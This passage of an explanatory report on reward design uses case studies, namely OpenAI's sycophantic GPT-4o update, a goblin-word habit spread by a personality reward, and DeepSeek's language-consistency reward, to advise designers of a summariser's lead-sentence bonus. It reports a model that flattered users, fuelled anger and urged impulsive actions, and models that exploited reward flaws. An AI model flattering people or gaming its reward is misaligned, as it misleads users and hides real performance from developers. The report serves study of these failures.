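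The hidden tests are probably harder, so some of the weaker models' losses may reflect lack of skill rather than exploitation. The agents also revised their programs in response to test results, whereas Pan and colleagues trained their networks on the flawed reward itself. Training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models and reports substantially more exploitation by the one trained with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues did find that more attempts failed to close the gap and sometimes widened it. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger summariser will make a lead bonus safer or more dangerous, and should repeat the audit after changing the model.

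### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no ablation of the new reward.

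Before release, offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none of them flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. It later called the release the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

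The ratings were people's reactions, so nobody could have calculated from a formula how much reward a flattering answer would earn, as a designer can for a fixed bonus per lead sentence. The two cases are alike in how added rewards combine. Take the earlier summaries A (three lead sentences, main reward 0.40) and B (one lead sentence, main reward 0.44). A bonus of 0.015 per lead sentence leaves B ahead, 0.455 to 0.445. A separate bonus of 0.015 for including a date, which only A earns, also leaves B ahead, 0.440 to 0.415. With both bonuses, A wins, 0.460 to 0.455. Testing each bonus alone would miss this, so the final test has to use the complete reward.

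Early approval from readers can also mislead. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, human judges rated the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries at 5.54. The openings were about 50% longer, and statistically adjusting for length lowered their rating to 5.68. A lead bonus that makes summaries longer could therefore win a reader test mainly because of the extra length.

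### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increases didn't look alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

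The cause was a reward that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style but unintentionally favoured words for creatures such as goblins. The investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without these words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score the outputs with them higher.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit could then also spread through later supervised training, because some of the model's outputs, which now mentioned goblins more often, were reused as examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

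OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so Codex, the company's coding tool, needed a written instruction to suppress the words.

This reward scored a general style and favoured one word by accident. A lead bonus is easier to monitor, because its designer chooses the feature deliberately and knows what to count. Its effects could still spread in a similar way. A summariser that earns a bonus for openings only in news reports may start to favour them in magazine features as well. If its summaries are later used to train a new model, the preference can outlast the bonus. A designer who removes a lead bonus should therefore also check the training data for summaries written under it, and count lead sentences in genres where the bonus never applied.

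### DeepSeek's reward for one language

An early DeepSeek reasoning model often mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning. To prevent this in R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If 90 of the 100 words in a piece of reasoning are in the target language, it earns a reward of 0.9, which the training program adds directly to the other rewards. Of the three cases, this is the most like a lead bonus because it uses a simple formula to reward a feature that a program can count.

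*DeepSeek-R1* also reports an ablation on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the language reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on, whereas with the reward, language consistency stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer output in one language and find it more readable. The ablation measured language consistency and test scores, so it shows the drop in coding scores more directly than the benefit to readers.

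DeepSeek's language reward favours answers written in one language, which users want for its own sake. The closest equivalent in a summariser is a lead bonus for readers who want the opening sentence, rather than one used as a hint. The designer could do as DeepSeek did, measuring how much the bonus reduces performance and deciding whether to accept the loss. DeepSeek's reward is also a proportion, so length alone doesn't increase it, whereas a fixed bonus per lead sentence adds up with each one included.

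Two other studies of language rewards help explain the choice. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward improved accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the reward and lost the answers in other languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) tests a reward even closer to a lead bonus, a fixed 0.5 for output that is mostly in the target language. The output must also meet a minimum length, because otherwise a very short answer could earn the bonus. On Korean mathematics problems, this bonus and two alternatives raised the share of target-language words from 0.3% to between 82% and 88%.

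DeepSeek's reward did not solve the problem for every language. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the R1 report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that the model may reason and answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. They suggest this may be because the starting model mainly used those two languages.
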